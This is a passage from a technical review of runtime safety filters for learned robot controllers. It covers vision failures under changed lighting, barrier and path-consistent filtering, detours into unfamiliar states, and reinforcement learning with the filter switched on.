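| Margin in the controller and an observation filter | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |

Suppose the robot has to come within 0.6 m of the wall to press a button. With an exact sensor, it can do so with a single margin, or with the trained controller and the action filter together. With the trained controller and the observation filter, it stops 10 cm too far away. The second subtraction adds no protection against errors within the bound, because one margin already keeps the robot 0.3 m from the wall in the worst case.

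Action filters can also count the same error twice. If the program that maps the surroundings has enlarged every obstacle by 0.2 m, and the filter then subtracts the error bound again, the robot also stops at 0.7 m. Engineers therefore have to find out where the system adds each allowance.

For the wall robot, the simplest solution is to give the trained controller the uncorrected reading and put the full error bound in an action filter. The margins then do not add, and the certificate does not depend on what the controller has learned. A controller without a margin of its own could receive the corrected reading, with the same action filter behind it. The controller would then slow the robot by itself, so the filter would rarely have to intervene, and the robot would still stop at 0.5 m. Zongo and Wei tested their two filters only separately, so it is still an open question whether combining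 them would also suit drones, whose learned manoeuvres the action filter may disrupt.

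## Lighting change and other shifts in camera images

The error bounds used so far are distances or speeds, which a camera does not measure directly. A program first has to find the obstacle in the image, and in poor light it may not find it at all.

Newer learned controllers cope well with changed lighting in simulation. In lighting tests devised by Fei and colleagues, three controllers from September and October 2026 had success rates of 86.8% (*ΔWAM*, 2026), 94.9% (*RoboSeed*, 2026) and 97.6% (*MachEmbodied-U0*, 2026). Success is still lower when the camera is moved, at 60.9% in *ΔWAM* and 65.7% in *RoboSeed*. These tests do not cover the separate vision programs that camera-based filters usually have.

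### From image to barrier

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS for robot arms controlled by a VLA. It turns an image into a barrier in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the object most likely to get in the way, for example "red milk carton".
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description, draws boxes around possible matches. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.
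3. AEGIS reads the depth $z$ of each pixel $(u,v)$ in the box and calculates the corresponding point in space, $z\,K^{-1}(u,v,1)^\top$, where $K$ describes the lens. It then converts the points to the robot's coordinates and adds points from a second depth sensor behind the workspace.
4. It discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.
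5. The barrier $h$ is the distance between this ellipsoid and another around the gripper. A quadratic program makes the smallest change to the VLA's action that satisfies the barrier condition.

The filter in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) also builds its barrier around a perceived obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, assuming that steps 1 to 4 found the right object and enclosed all of it.

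Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 scenarios with an everyday object near the target or in the arm's path. π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without the filter and 68.9% with it. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles over. They trace the remaining collisions mainly to vision errors, in which the filter picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or removed too many of its points. In other collisions, a part of the arm that the barrier does not cover hit something. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier while the VLA is generating its actions and reports 82.8% collision avoidance on the same benchmark.

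### What bad light can do at each step

Hu and colleagues report no tests in dim or coloured light, so the likely effects have to come from other measurements or from reasoning.

AEGIS asks the vision-language model to name the obstacle by colour and type, so under red light a white carton may become a "red carton". In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded a real robot arm inside a curtained enclosure with eight programmable lamps, and found that a coloured cube can nearly disappear from the image under light of the same colour. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would mislead a filter.

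Wu (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image*, altered 5,000 photographs and tested how well six detectors found and outlined the objects in them. A small version of Grounding DINO scored 31.3 on the originals, 28.5 on the darkest versions and 30.4 on the brightest. Strong noise reduced its score to 18.1 and strong blur to 15.1. Darkening alone did little harm, but Wu darkened the photographs digitally, which adds no noise. Real dim light is probably worse, because a camera either amplifies the weak signal, which adds noise, or exposes for longer, which blurs anything that moves. Replacing the detector may not help much, since *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) ranks Grounding DINO among the more robust detectors.

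Glare and deep shadow can also make depth measurements fail. A stereo camera, like those on Hu and colleagues' real robot, calculates depth by matching features between two images, and such lighting leaves it fewer features to match. Some cameras use a learned model to fill the resulting gaps in depth. In the grasping tests of *A Benchmarking Study of Vision-based Robotic Grasping Algorithms* (2025), a camera of this kind usually improved the results but worsened them for a few objects, possibly because of false depth. If glare removed half of an obstacle's points, AEGIS would fit its ellipsoid to the other half.

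Light has no direct effect on the last step, but the quadratic program enforces a misplaced barrier just as it would a correct one.

A moved camera causes a different kind of error. If a knock turns the camera by 2°, a point one metre away appears to move by about 3.5 cm. A worst-case barrier can allow for this error if engineers know how far the camera might turn.

### Tracking obstacles with the controller's own attention

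Vision-language models are too slow to run at every control step. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, point out that filters like AEGIS usually run the model once, at the start, so the barrier stays where it was if the obstacle moves. Their filter, KNOWS, updates its obstacle estimates 20 times a second.

At the start, a segmentation program outlines every movable object, and KNOWS uses the depth data to fit an ellipsoid to each. After that, it updates only the ellipsoids' centres. If the arm hides an object, KNOWS keeps the object's last known position. If it confuses two objects, it uses colour to tell them apart.

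KNOWS also has to identify which object the arm should touch. Park and colleagues found that an attention head, a part of the network that weighs the patches of the image, concentrates in π0.5 on the object the arm is about to approach. KNOWS treats every other object as an obstacle. If no object stands out clearly, it treats everything as an obstacle.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that fixes the obstacle's position at the start. The collision rates below are averages over the four groups of tasks:

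| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The fixed filter received the obstacle's exact outline from the simulator, so errors in KNOWS's vision may explain part of its disadvantage with static obstacles. The updates take an average of 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, so an update more than 1 millisecond slower than average would exceed the limit.

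Park and colleagues did not vary the light either. If the segmentation program missed an object in the dark, KNOWS would not treat it as an obstacle. A change in the colour of the light could disrupt the colour matching. If the attention was on the wrong object, KNOWS would exempt a real obstacle.

### A missed object has no error size

Suppose the wall robot finds the wall with a camera. If the camera places the wall at 1.05 m instead of 1.0 m, a filter with an error bound of 5 cm can allow for the difference. If the detector misses the wall, the filter has no barrier to enforce and passes any speed. This is equivalent to placing the wall infinitely far away, so only an infinite error bound would cover it, and the robot could then never move.

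A small change in the image can make a detector miss an object entirely, because detectors usually report only objects above a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and slightly dimmer light lowers the confidence for a wall from 0.51 to 0.49, the wall disappears from the filter's map.

Engineers can instead limit the probability of a miss. Unlike the error of a range sensor, this probability depends on the scenes the robot encounters, so a limit measured in one building may not hold in another, or in the same building at night.

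### Statistical guarantees for what the robot sees

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, limit the probability of a miss by enlarging the detector's boxes. For each of about 400 rooms where the positions of all obstacles are known, they calculate how much the boxes must grow to cover every obstacle from every viewpoint the robot might use. They use conformal prediction to set the enlargement so that the boxes have a chosen probability of covering every obstacle in a new room of the same kind.

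This does measure the error from a missed object, by how far the boxes around other objects have to grow to cover it. If misses are common, the boxes fill the room and the robot cannot move. To be less cautious, the robot combines views from several positions and avoids only the space that every view marks as occupied.

Calibrating for every viewpoint matters because the enlarged boxes change the robot's route and therefore what it sees. When Dixit and colleagues calibrated for an average viewpoint, the rate of missed obstacles exceeded the chosen limit at every level they tested. In 100 simulated rooms and 30 real arrangements of chairs, their method improved safety by up to 40% over the alternatives. The guarantee covers only static obstacles and rooms that resemble the calibration rooms, so it does not apply in the dark if the calibration rooms were all well lit.

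A safety filter with a valid guarantee can still have a dangerous weakness. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that do not locate obstacles explicitly. An encoder network compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent, and a second network uses the latent to estimate whether an action is safe. In the paper's simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a block that appears only in the camera image.

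The filter was calibrated to accept at most about 2% of unsafe actions. When it used the planner's encoder, it accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The encoder had learned to predict the ball's motion and had left the block out of the latent, although the block was plainly visible. Dim light could similarly concentrate a filter's errors. If 2% of all dangerous situations occur in dim light, a filter could miss every one of them and still satisfy a 2% limit.

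### Recognising an unfamiliar image

A filter can also become more cautious when an image looks unfamiliar. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes an earlier method, UNISafe, in which several networks predict the next latent and the filter treats strong disagreement between their predictions as a sign of danger. The paper's own method compares the predicted latent with the one calculated from the next image. When recent differences are larger, the filter covers a wider range of possible latents and uses the worst safety value in that range. ATOM-CBF uses a similar idea in its changing error bound.

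An ordinary latent filter that doesn't allow for such errors can overestimate safety and intervene too late, as *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) shows. The paper's remedy is again to allow for a range of possible errors, which it calibrates on 200 recorded runs.

Comparing predictions with images works best when the light changes suddenly. If the room was dark from the start, the predicted latent may match the latent from the new image because both lack the obstacle. UNISafe does not depend on a sudden change, but its networks could all make the same mistake if they were trained on the same well-lit images.

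### Does safety training survive new colours and lights?

Besides using image augmentation, developers can train a controller to keep away from danger and then test whether it still does so in unfamiliar light. Tayal and Nambi (2026) did this in simulation with *ShieldVLA*, which, despite its name, is a training method and not a runtime filter.

During training, a vision-language model scores each camera frame for dangers such as a close obstacle or a blocked path. A second network, the safety critic, learns from these scores to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot will encounter, much as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The training algorithm improves only the task reward when the critic predicts that the controller's action is safe, and only safety otherwise. At runtime the controller, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, runs without the scores, the critic or any filter.

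Tayal and Nambi compared it with SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises safety violations throughout training. They tested both with colours absent from training, such as purple and teal, and in dim and warm light, with 200 episodes per variant. Success means reaching the goal without any violation, and the safety cost is the average total per episode:

| Task | Condition | SafeVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA success | ShieldVLA cost |
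|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, navigation | Normal | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.9 |
| | New colours | 29% | 22.6 | 51% | 7.8 |
| | New light | 30% | 22.7 | 59% | 5.7 |
| Household robot, navigation | Normal | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| | New colours | 54% | 3.42 | 70% | 1.17 |
| | New light | 59% | 2.33 | 64% | 0.91 |
| Household robot, fetching | Normal | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| | New colours | 31% | 15.1 | 45% | 6.20 |
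| | New light | 32% | 8.33 | 45% | 6.33 |

ShieldVLA has the lower cost in every row. New colours hurt SafeVLA much more, raising its cost by 55% to 88%. The evidence on light is more mixed, because in the fetching task SafeVLA's cost fell slightly while ShieldVLA's rose. When Tayal and Nambi repeated ShieldVLA's training under normal conditions, its cost on these tasks had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6, so its small changes in the table may be due to chance. The table omits their test labelled as a combination of colour and light because they describe it in two incompatible ways.

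The controller may have learned to keep a greater distance, which leaves more room for mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. This is a more likely explanation than the paper's suggestion that the critic becomes more cautious when the image is unclear, so that training switches from reward to safety sooner. Neither the critic nor the switch operates at runtime, so they cannot explain the results. The controller still failed to finish safely in 30% to 55% of episodes.

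### Given positions and inferred positions

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) measures how much worse a filter performs when it has to find obstacles in images. The filter takes a written rule, such as "avoid the milk box", and uses a learned reachability value to check whether the next action would break it. One version receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, while the other receives two camera images and processes them with the vision-language part of π0.5.

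| Task and measure | No filter | Filter given positions | Filter using images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |

With only 50 scenes per task, small differences mean little, but the gaps in wiping and in stacking four blocks are probably real. When Tabbara and colleagues trained a separate filter for each rule, the gap in wiping was even larger, with collisions in 18% of scenes for filters given positions and 58% for filters using images. Even with exact positions, the general filter had collisions in nearly half the scenes of the first two tasks, so vision is not the only cause of collisions.

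In the collision tasks, the main visual difficulty was the lack of depth information. When the arm overlapped an obstacle in the image, the filter could not determine whether they were touching or one was behind the other. In some stacking runs, the filter steered the arm out of the camera's view and then had to evaluate actions from images that did not show the whole arm.

With three blocks, the order was right in 82% of scenes, and unfamiliar colours made no clear difference. With four blocks, unfamiliar colours reduced this share from 64% to 44%. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether eleven vision-language models could detect violations in single frames. The model with the highest overall accuracy detected 56% of the violations, and several detected almost none, so general-purpose models cannot yet be relied on to judge safety.

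### When one bad image defeats both layers

If the controller and the filter depend on the same camera, one bad image can make both fail, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose the light is bad in 5% of runs. In those runs, the controller steers towards an obstacle half the time and the filter misses the obstacle half the time. Neither fails in good light, so each fails in 2.5% of all runs. If the failures were independent, both would fail together in 0.06% of runs, or one in 1,600. But they fail together in a quarter of the badly lit runs, which is 1.25% of all runs, or one in 80. The filter still halves the number of collisions, but multiplying the two failure rates gives a collision rate 20 times too low.

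The risk is greater when the layers also share a network. KNOWS gets its target from the controller's attention. Across 80 recorded episodes, this attention was noticeably less focused on the target early in the episodes that later failed, so the signal may be least reliable when the controller most needs a filter. KNOWS reduces the risk by exempting nothing when the attention is unclear, but this does not help if the attention is clear and wrong. The image-based filter by Tabbara and colleagues would share much of its network with a π0.5 controller. They tested it only with scripted controllers that knew the true positions, so their results do not include common-cause failures.

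Mootz and colleagues tested a partial remedy, a separate encoder trained only to predict safety. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter that shared the planner's encoder classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair. With its own encoder, the filter classified the action correctly in both scenes in 86% of pairs. It accepted 2.9% of the actions that the block made unsafe, down from 15.3%, and rejected about half as many safe actions. The planner reached 72% of its goals with this filter, the same as with no filter, compared with 39% when the filter shared its encoder.

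They also prove that no encoder can distinguish two situations that produce the same image and the same readings from the other sensors. A separate encoder can detect a block that the planner's encoder ignored, but not one that glare has completely hidden in the image.

A second network may fail in the same way as the first. *Robust Onion* (2026) found that detectors with similar image-processing networks lose accuracy to a similar degree when images deteriorate. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports the same steady loss of accuracy in four detectors.

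### What a separate sensor costs

A range sensor can detect an obstacle that the camera misses, but this only helps if the filter uses the sensor's readings independently of the camera image. In AEGIS, the second depth sensor only adds points to objects that the vision-language model and the detector have already found in the camera image, so if they miss an object, its depth readings go unused.

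A more independent design treats everything the range sensor detects as an obstacle. The wall robot could calculate its speed limit from the shorter of the camera and range sensor distances. If each sensor misses the wall 5% of the time and the misses are independent, both miss it only 0.25% of the time. But the robot also slows down whenever either sensor detects something that is not there. If each sensor independently does so 5% of the time, false alarms rise to almost 10%.

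For a robot arm, the larger problem is that a range sensor cannot distinguish an obstacle from the cup the arm is supposed to pick up. A filter that keeps the gripper away from both makes the task impossible, so the camera has to identify the cup for the filter to exempt it. A bad image could make the filter exempt the wrong object. This would do less damage than a bad image does when the camera has to find every obstacle, because the filter still treats all the other objects as obstacles even if the camera misses them.

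The extra sensor also has its own bias, and engineers have to calibrate its position relative to the camera. Light can disturb optical range sensors too, so the extra sensor's failures may not be fully independent of the camera's.

Leaving the camera out is rarely practical. Mootz and colleagues also trained a filter that received only the ball's position and speed. Without information about the block, it had to reject 56% of safe actions to meet the same 2% limit, compared with 16% for the filter with a camera and its own encoder.

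## Filters added after training: corrections that lead into unfamiliar states

A filter can detect every obstacle, prevent every collision and still make the robot fail at its task. Suppose engineers add a barrier filter to a VLA that has learned to put a sponge into a basket. In the demonstrations, the arm always took the direct route, but now a box stands in the way. The run goes wrong in stages:

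1. The VLA proposes to move straight ahead. The filter changes the action so that the gripper passes to the left of the box.
2. After several corrections, the arm is 10 cm away from every demonstrated route. The wrist camera shows the basket from an angle that was never in the training data.
3. With no similar example to draw on, the VLA proposes a poor action. It may steer back towards the box or open the gripper too early.
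4. The filter blocks the move towards the box, which takes another correction. It lets the gripper open, because dropping a sponge breaks no safety rule. The task fails without a collision.

Even without a filter, a controller's small errors can carry the robot out of the demonstrated states, but a filter can push it much further in a single correction, while the safety certificate still holds. The wall robot has not had this problem so far because it moves along a single line, so its filter changes its speed but not its route. For the drones, Zongo and Wei attributed the failure of action filtering to corrections that broke up learned manoeuvres.

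### After the detour

In *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the third stage separately. Their controller was a diffusion policy, a network that refines random numbers step by step into a chunk of actions. It learned from 100 obstacle-free demonstrations to pick up and place an object. A separate program pushed the real arm away from anything its proximity sensors detected.

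Son and colleagues then started the arm from eight poses typical of those it reaches after such an avoidance, with ten trials each. The controller finished the task in only 25.0% of trials. They added a guidance program that compares the current camera image with the demonstrations and, if the match is poor, steers the controller towards actions that should bring the arm back to familiar states. The program uses a learned model to predict where each action leads. With a model trained on the demonstrations and the controller's ordinary mistakes, success rose to 63.8%. With recordings of real avoidance, in which a person helped the arm back whenever it got stuck, success reached 91.3%, so the arm could finish from these poses even though the controller had not learned how.

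Unfamiliar states can also create new dangers. In two example runs without guidance, the arm avoided the obstacle but then hit the work surface in one and dropped the object in the other.

### Two tasks with a blocked path

*Intervention-Robust VLA* tests the whole sequence on a real arm and proposes a remedy called InteR-VLA. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or push a drawer shut, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The filter worked like AEGIS.

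Two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, learned each task from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more that were all ordinary, all varied-route or all avoidance demonstrations. In ordinary demonstrations, the demonstrator took the direct route and any obstacles were out of the way. In varied-route demonstrations, nothing blocked the path, but the demonstrator followed a curve or kept to the left or right. In avoidance demonstrations, an obstacle blocked the path and the demonstrator went over it or around either side.

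The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task:

| Task and VLA | Ordinary data, no filter | Ordinary data, filter | Varied routes, filter | Avoidance routes, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

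Every run without the filter involved a collision, so safe success in the first column was zero. The 240 filtered runs had no collisions. For π0.5 on the sponge task, the filter raised safety from 0 to 1.00 but cut success from 0.30 to 0.05. That drop, from six successes to one, could be chance, but the drop from nine to one on the drawer task is less likely to be. GR00T N1.5 also did worse with the filter on the drawer task, but not on the sponge task, so the harm depends on the controller as well as the filter.

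The task in the first column is easier, because an arm that is allowed to hit the obstacle doesn't have to go around it. This may explain part of the drop. But the last two columns show that the harder task was feasible, and that more varied demonstrations restored most of the success or increased it.

Variety in the demonstrations seems to matter more than their number. With the same number of demonstrations, safe success on the sponge task rose as the demonstrator used one, then two, then three routes around the obstacle. When π0.5 received 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, the two varied sets still gave safe success rates of 60% and 50%, compared with 5% for ordinary data. The benefit also carried over between tasks, as π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs after training on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer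 task.

The varied sets also helped with obstacles of new sizes, types and positions, beating ordinary data by at least 0.20 in every setting. In two harder tests, one with two obstacles at once and one with an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object, safe success was at least 0.55 with the varied sets, compared with 0 and 0.05 for ordinary data.

### The coverage argument

The paper explains the improvement by comparing how often different states occur. Let $p_0(s)$ describe how often state $s$ occurs in the ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu(s)$ how often it occurs in the new ones, and $p_{\mathbb S}(s)$ how often the filtered robot visits it in use. If a share $\beta$ of all demonstrations is new, the combined training data has the distribution

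$$p_{\mathcal D'}(s) = (1-\beta)\,p_0(s) + \beta\,p_\nu(s)$$

In the main experiment, $\beta$ was 150/200, or 0.75. The paper measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,r) = \int |q(s)-r(s)|\,ds$$

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no states in common. (Many textbooks halve it.) By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\mathcal D'},p_{\mathbb S}) \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S}) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb S})$$

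Now suppose that the new demonstrations are closer to filtered use than the ordinary ones:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb S}) < \mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S})$$

For any $\beta > 0$, the right-hand side of the previous inequality is then less than $\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S})$, so the combined data is closer to filtered use than the ordinary data alone.

For example, suppose the filtered arm spends 40% of its time on the direct route, 30% to the left of it and 30% to the right. The ordinary demonstrations all take the direct route, so their distance is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2. New demonstrations split evenly between left and right have a distance of 0.8. With $\beta = 0.75$, the combined data has a distance of 0.3.

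This result assumes that the filter pushes the arm sideways. If the filter lifts the arm over the obstacle instead, the same new demonstrations have a distance of 2.0, and the combined data has a distance of 1.5, which is worse than the 1.2 for ordinary data alone. Before deployment, developers can only guess which way the filter will push, because the states that the filtered robot visits depend on the controller, the filter and the surroundings.

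The proof also treats $p_{\mathbb S}$ as fixed, although retraining changes the controller and therefore the states it visits. Total variation ignores the distance between states, so it treats a demonstration 1 cm from the filtered path as no more similar to that path than one 50 cm away, although a network may well generalise from the closer one. Better coverage does not guarantee success either. The inequality makes the remedy plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

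### Removing the filter

If varied demonstrations teach a controller to go around obstacles, it might no longer need the filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* tests this with π0.5 on the sponge task. The table shows the share of runs without a collision:

| Training data | Familiar obstacles, no filter | Unfamiliar obstacles, no filter | Either kind, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied routes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
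| Avoidance routes | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

π0.5 needed both the filter and varied training data. When trained on ordinary data, it rarely finished the task, although the filter prevented collisions. Without the filter, it still collided in one fifth to two thirds of runs after training on varied data.

Some of the improvement from varied data may come from fewer filter interventions instead of better recovery after them. In the table, the controller trained on varied routes avoided the familiar obstacles in 80% of runs, even though it had seen no obstacle in its path, while the controller trained on ordinary data hit them every time. It probably sometimes took a curved route that happened to avoid the obstacle, which left the filter less to correct. Counting the interventions in each run would separate the two effects.

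### Filters that raise success

AEGIS had the opposite effect on π0.5 in simulation, raising both task success and safety. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmark with a new way of detecting collisions, and success rose again, from 49.1% to 68.1%. Corrections can save a run by preventing a collision, but they may also make it fail by leading the robot into unfamiliar states, so the net effect depends on which happens more often.

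Their own filter, VLPSA, protects the whole arm and any object it holds. It avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS, but success rose only to 55.5%. On tasks that vary the target object, success fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0%. In some of the failures, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the VLA then tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. *Safety Filtering While Training* similarly suggests that a more cautious filter may cause a larger distribution shift, which is one reason to train the controller with the filter on.

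*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) added a filter to controllers tasked with picking a can out of clutter in simulation. A diffusion policy's success rate fell from 78% to 68%, and its runs took nearly twice as long because the filter's commands often opposed the controller's. But without the filter, many of the policy's successes involved collisions because it pushed the clutter aside. The filter raised its rate of safe success from 58% to 68%. For ACT, another controller that outputs chunks of actions, safe success fell from 62% to 58%.

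A low collision rate may therefore be a poor measure of whether a filtered robot is useful. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 with an AEGIS-style filter that also covered parts of the arm. When the robot had to pick up a cube among fixed obstacles, 23% of episodes ended in a collision, 15% succeeded safely, and 62% failed without a collision. The filter did not cause all of these failures, since π0.5 also failed in 28% of episodes with no obstacles. But Zou and colleagues found that, in the collision-free failures, small corrections close to the cube often spoiled the grasp and long detours took the arm away from its usual motion. With moving obstacles, some runs failed so early that the arm never reached the dangerous part, which lowered the collision rate without making the robot better at avoiding obstacles.

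### Braking along the planned path

Instead of preparing the controller for detours, engineers can build a filter that never makes them. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, call this path-consistent safety filtering. Their filter may slow or stop the arm, but only along the path that the controller has already planned:

1. The filter converts the controller's chunk of actions into a series of joint positions and calculates a smooth, fast trajectory through them.
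2. It takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a braking motion along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during this motion and all the space a person could reach in the same time. The calculation allows for sensor delay, measurement error and the person's top speed.
4. If the arm would stop before the two spaces could overlap, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise it follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

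The filter can repeat the check a thousand times a second. For tasks that require touch, it permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy stays below an injury limit. When the robot feeds a person with a fork, that limit is 0.001 joules.

Braking could itself lead to unfamiliar states if the controller observes the robot's speed. Römer and colleagues therefore gave their controllers on real robots only camera images and joint angles, so a slow arm produces much the same observation as a fast one in the same position.

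They compared their filter with a barrier filter that could push the arm aside. The simulated tasks had a moving ball on the table, with 100 runs per task. The real arm worked beside a person in most tests, with 30 runs per test, though a printed face replaced the person in the measured feeding runs. The table gives task success:

| Test | Filter off | Barrier filter | Path-consistent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
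| Simulation, average of three tasks | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Real arm, sorting blocks | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Real arm, average of four tests | 0.79 | not tested | 0.80 |

Braking had almost no effect on success. A second version of the filter, which allowed gentle contact, reached 0.72 in simulation. On the real arm, the filter prevented every violation of the safety limits. Without it, the arm violated them 56% of the time on average. A violation meant that the arm moved too fast for how close a person might be, and did not necessarily involve hitting anyone.

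Recorded paths from the sorting test support the explanation that the barrier filter pushed the arm into unfamiliar states. It often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the controller struggled to bring it back. The path-consistent filter kept the arm within that region.

The simulated gap is a poorer measure of the benefit of staying on the path. When Römer and colleagues limited their own filter to planning one action at a time, its success rate fell to 0.41, so planning for the whole chunk also matters a great deal. The results for AEGIS also show that a success rate of 0.04 is far from typical of barrier filters.

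### When the obstacle stays

Braking works if the hazard goes away. When a person reaches across the table and then withdraws their hand, the arm continues from where it stopped. But if a box were on the path, the arm would stop in front of it and wait forever. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving hazards and leave fixed or nearly fixed obstacles to future work.

Every run in the InteR-VLA experiment had such an obstacle on the direct path. If the controller always planned the direct route, a path-consistent filter would have prevented the collisions, but the robot would have completed none of the tasks. Son and colleagues observed this on their real arm with a simpler stopping rule. In their example runs, the obstacle stayed within the stopping distance, so the arm stood still until time ran out.

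The two remedies therefore suit different hazards, and a robot could use both. It could brake first and detour only if the path stays blocked for several seconds. It would then enter unfamiliar states less often but would still need varied demonstrations for the remaining detours.

Zou and colleagues' method, VLA-Stem, learns when to wait and when to go around an obstacle. A small network between the VLA and the motors receives the VLA's planned path and the obstacles' positions. Training rewards the network for staying near the path but lets it change the timing. When picking up the cube among fixed obstacles, VLA-Stem succeeded safely in 52% of episodes, compared with 15% for the barrier filter. But it offers no formal guarantee of safety, and it still collided with obstacles in 23% of episodes even though the simulator supplied their exact positions.

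## Training the controller with the filter switched on

Developers added filters to the controllers in the previous section only after training. In reinforcement learning, they can instead switch the filter on from the start, so the controller trains with the corrections it will receive in use. This removes much of the mismatch between training and use but can also produce a controller that is safe only while the filter stays on.

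### One action proposed, another carried out

At each training step the controller proposes an action $u_k$, the filter $\phi$ turns it into $\phi(x_k,u_k)$, and the robot carries out the second action. The next state and the reward both follow from what the robot did, not from what the controller proposed:

$$x_{k+1} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid x_k, \phi(x_k,u_k)\big), \qquad r_k = r\big(x_k, \phi(x_k,u_k)\big)$$

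The filter is part of the environment the learning algorithm trains in, like friction. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training this way does not reduce performance in the long run if the filter is perfect in Hsu and colleagues' sense. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged, so every safe way of doing the task is still available and earns the same reward. The robot also never carries out an unsafe action, so it cannot earn more than the best safe controller would.

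This result holds only if the same filter stays on during use. *FAITH* uses the same filter in training and in use, although that filter is learned and imperfect. Its simulated humanoid trained on the task reward alone, with no penalty for unsafe proposals. It walked with a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. Wu and colleagues also keep the training filter on during use.

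A controller that trained with a filter can become less safe or less successful when engineers remove the filter. This loss is called filter dependence. Suppose the wall robot is 1.0 m from the wall, where its filter allows at most 0.7 m/s. Proposals of 0.7, 1.0 and 5 m/s all make the robot drive at 0.7 m/s and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. Which one the controller ends up proposing depends partly on its initial weights. Without the filter, one controller might drive at 0.7 m/s and another at 5 m/s.

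### What to record when the filter intervenes

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of states, actions and rewards. After an intervention there are two actions to choose from, and the choice affects what the controller learns. In the example, suppose the controller proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter lowers this to 0.7 m/s, and the robot earns a reward of 0.7:

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Lesson for the controller |
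|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the proposed action | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 | Proposing 1.0 m/s works |
| Keep the corrected action | 0.7 m/s | 0.7 | Driving at 0.7 m/s works |
| Keep the proposed action and penalise the intervention | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 minus a penalty | Proposing 1.0 m/s is worse than proposing 0.7 m/s |

The penalty can be the same for every intervention or grow with the size of the correction. *Safety Filtering While Training* uses the squared difference between the proposed and filtered actions, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 1, a correction of 0.3 gives a penalty of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Unlike a collision penalty, this one applies before anything has gone wrong, and it reflects how unsafe the proposed action was.

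Recording the corrected action is risky with some algorithms. On-policy algorithms, such as the widely used PPO, learn from actions that the current controller chose and use the probability of each choice in their calculations. The filter's corrected action may be one that the controller would almost never choose. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC, can learn from actions from any source, so they can treat the filter's corrections as expert examples.

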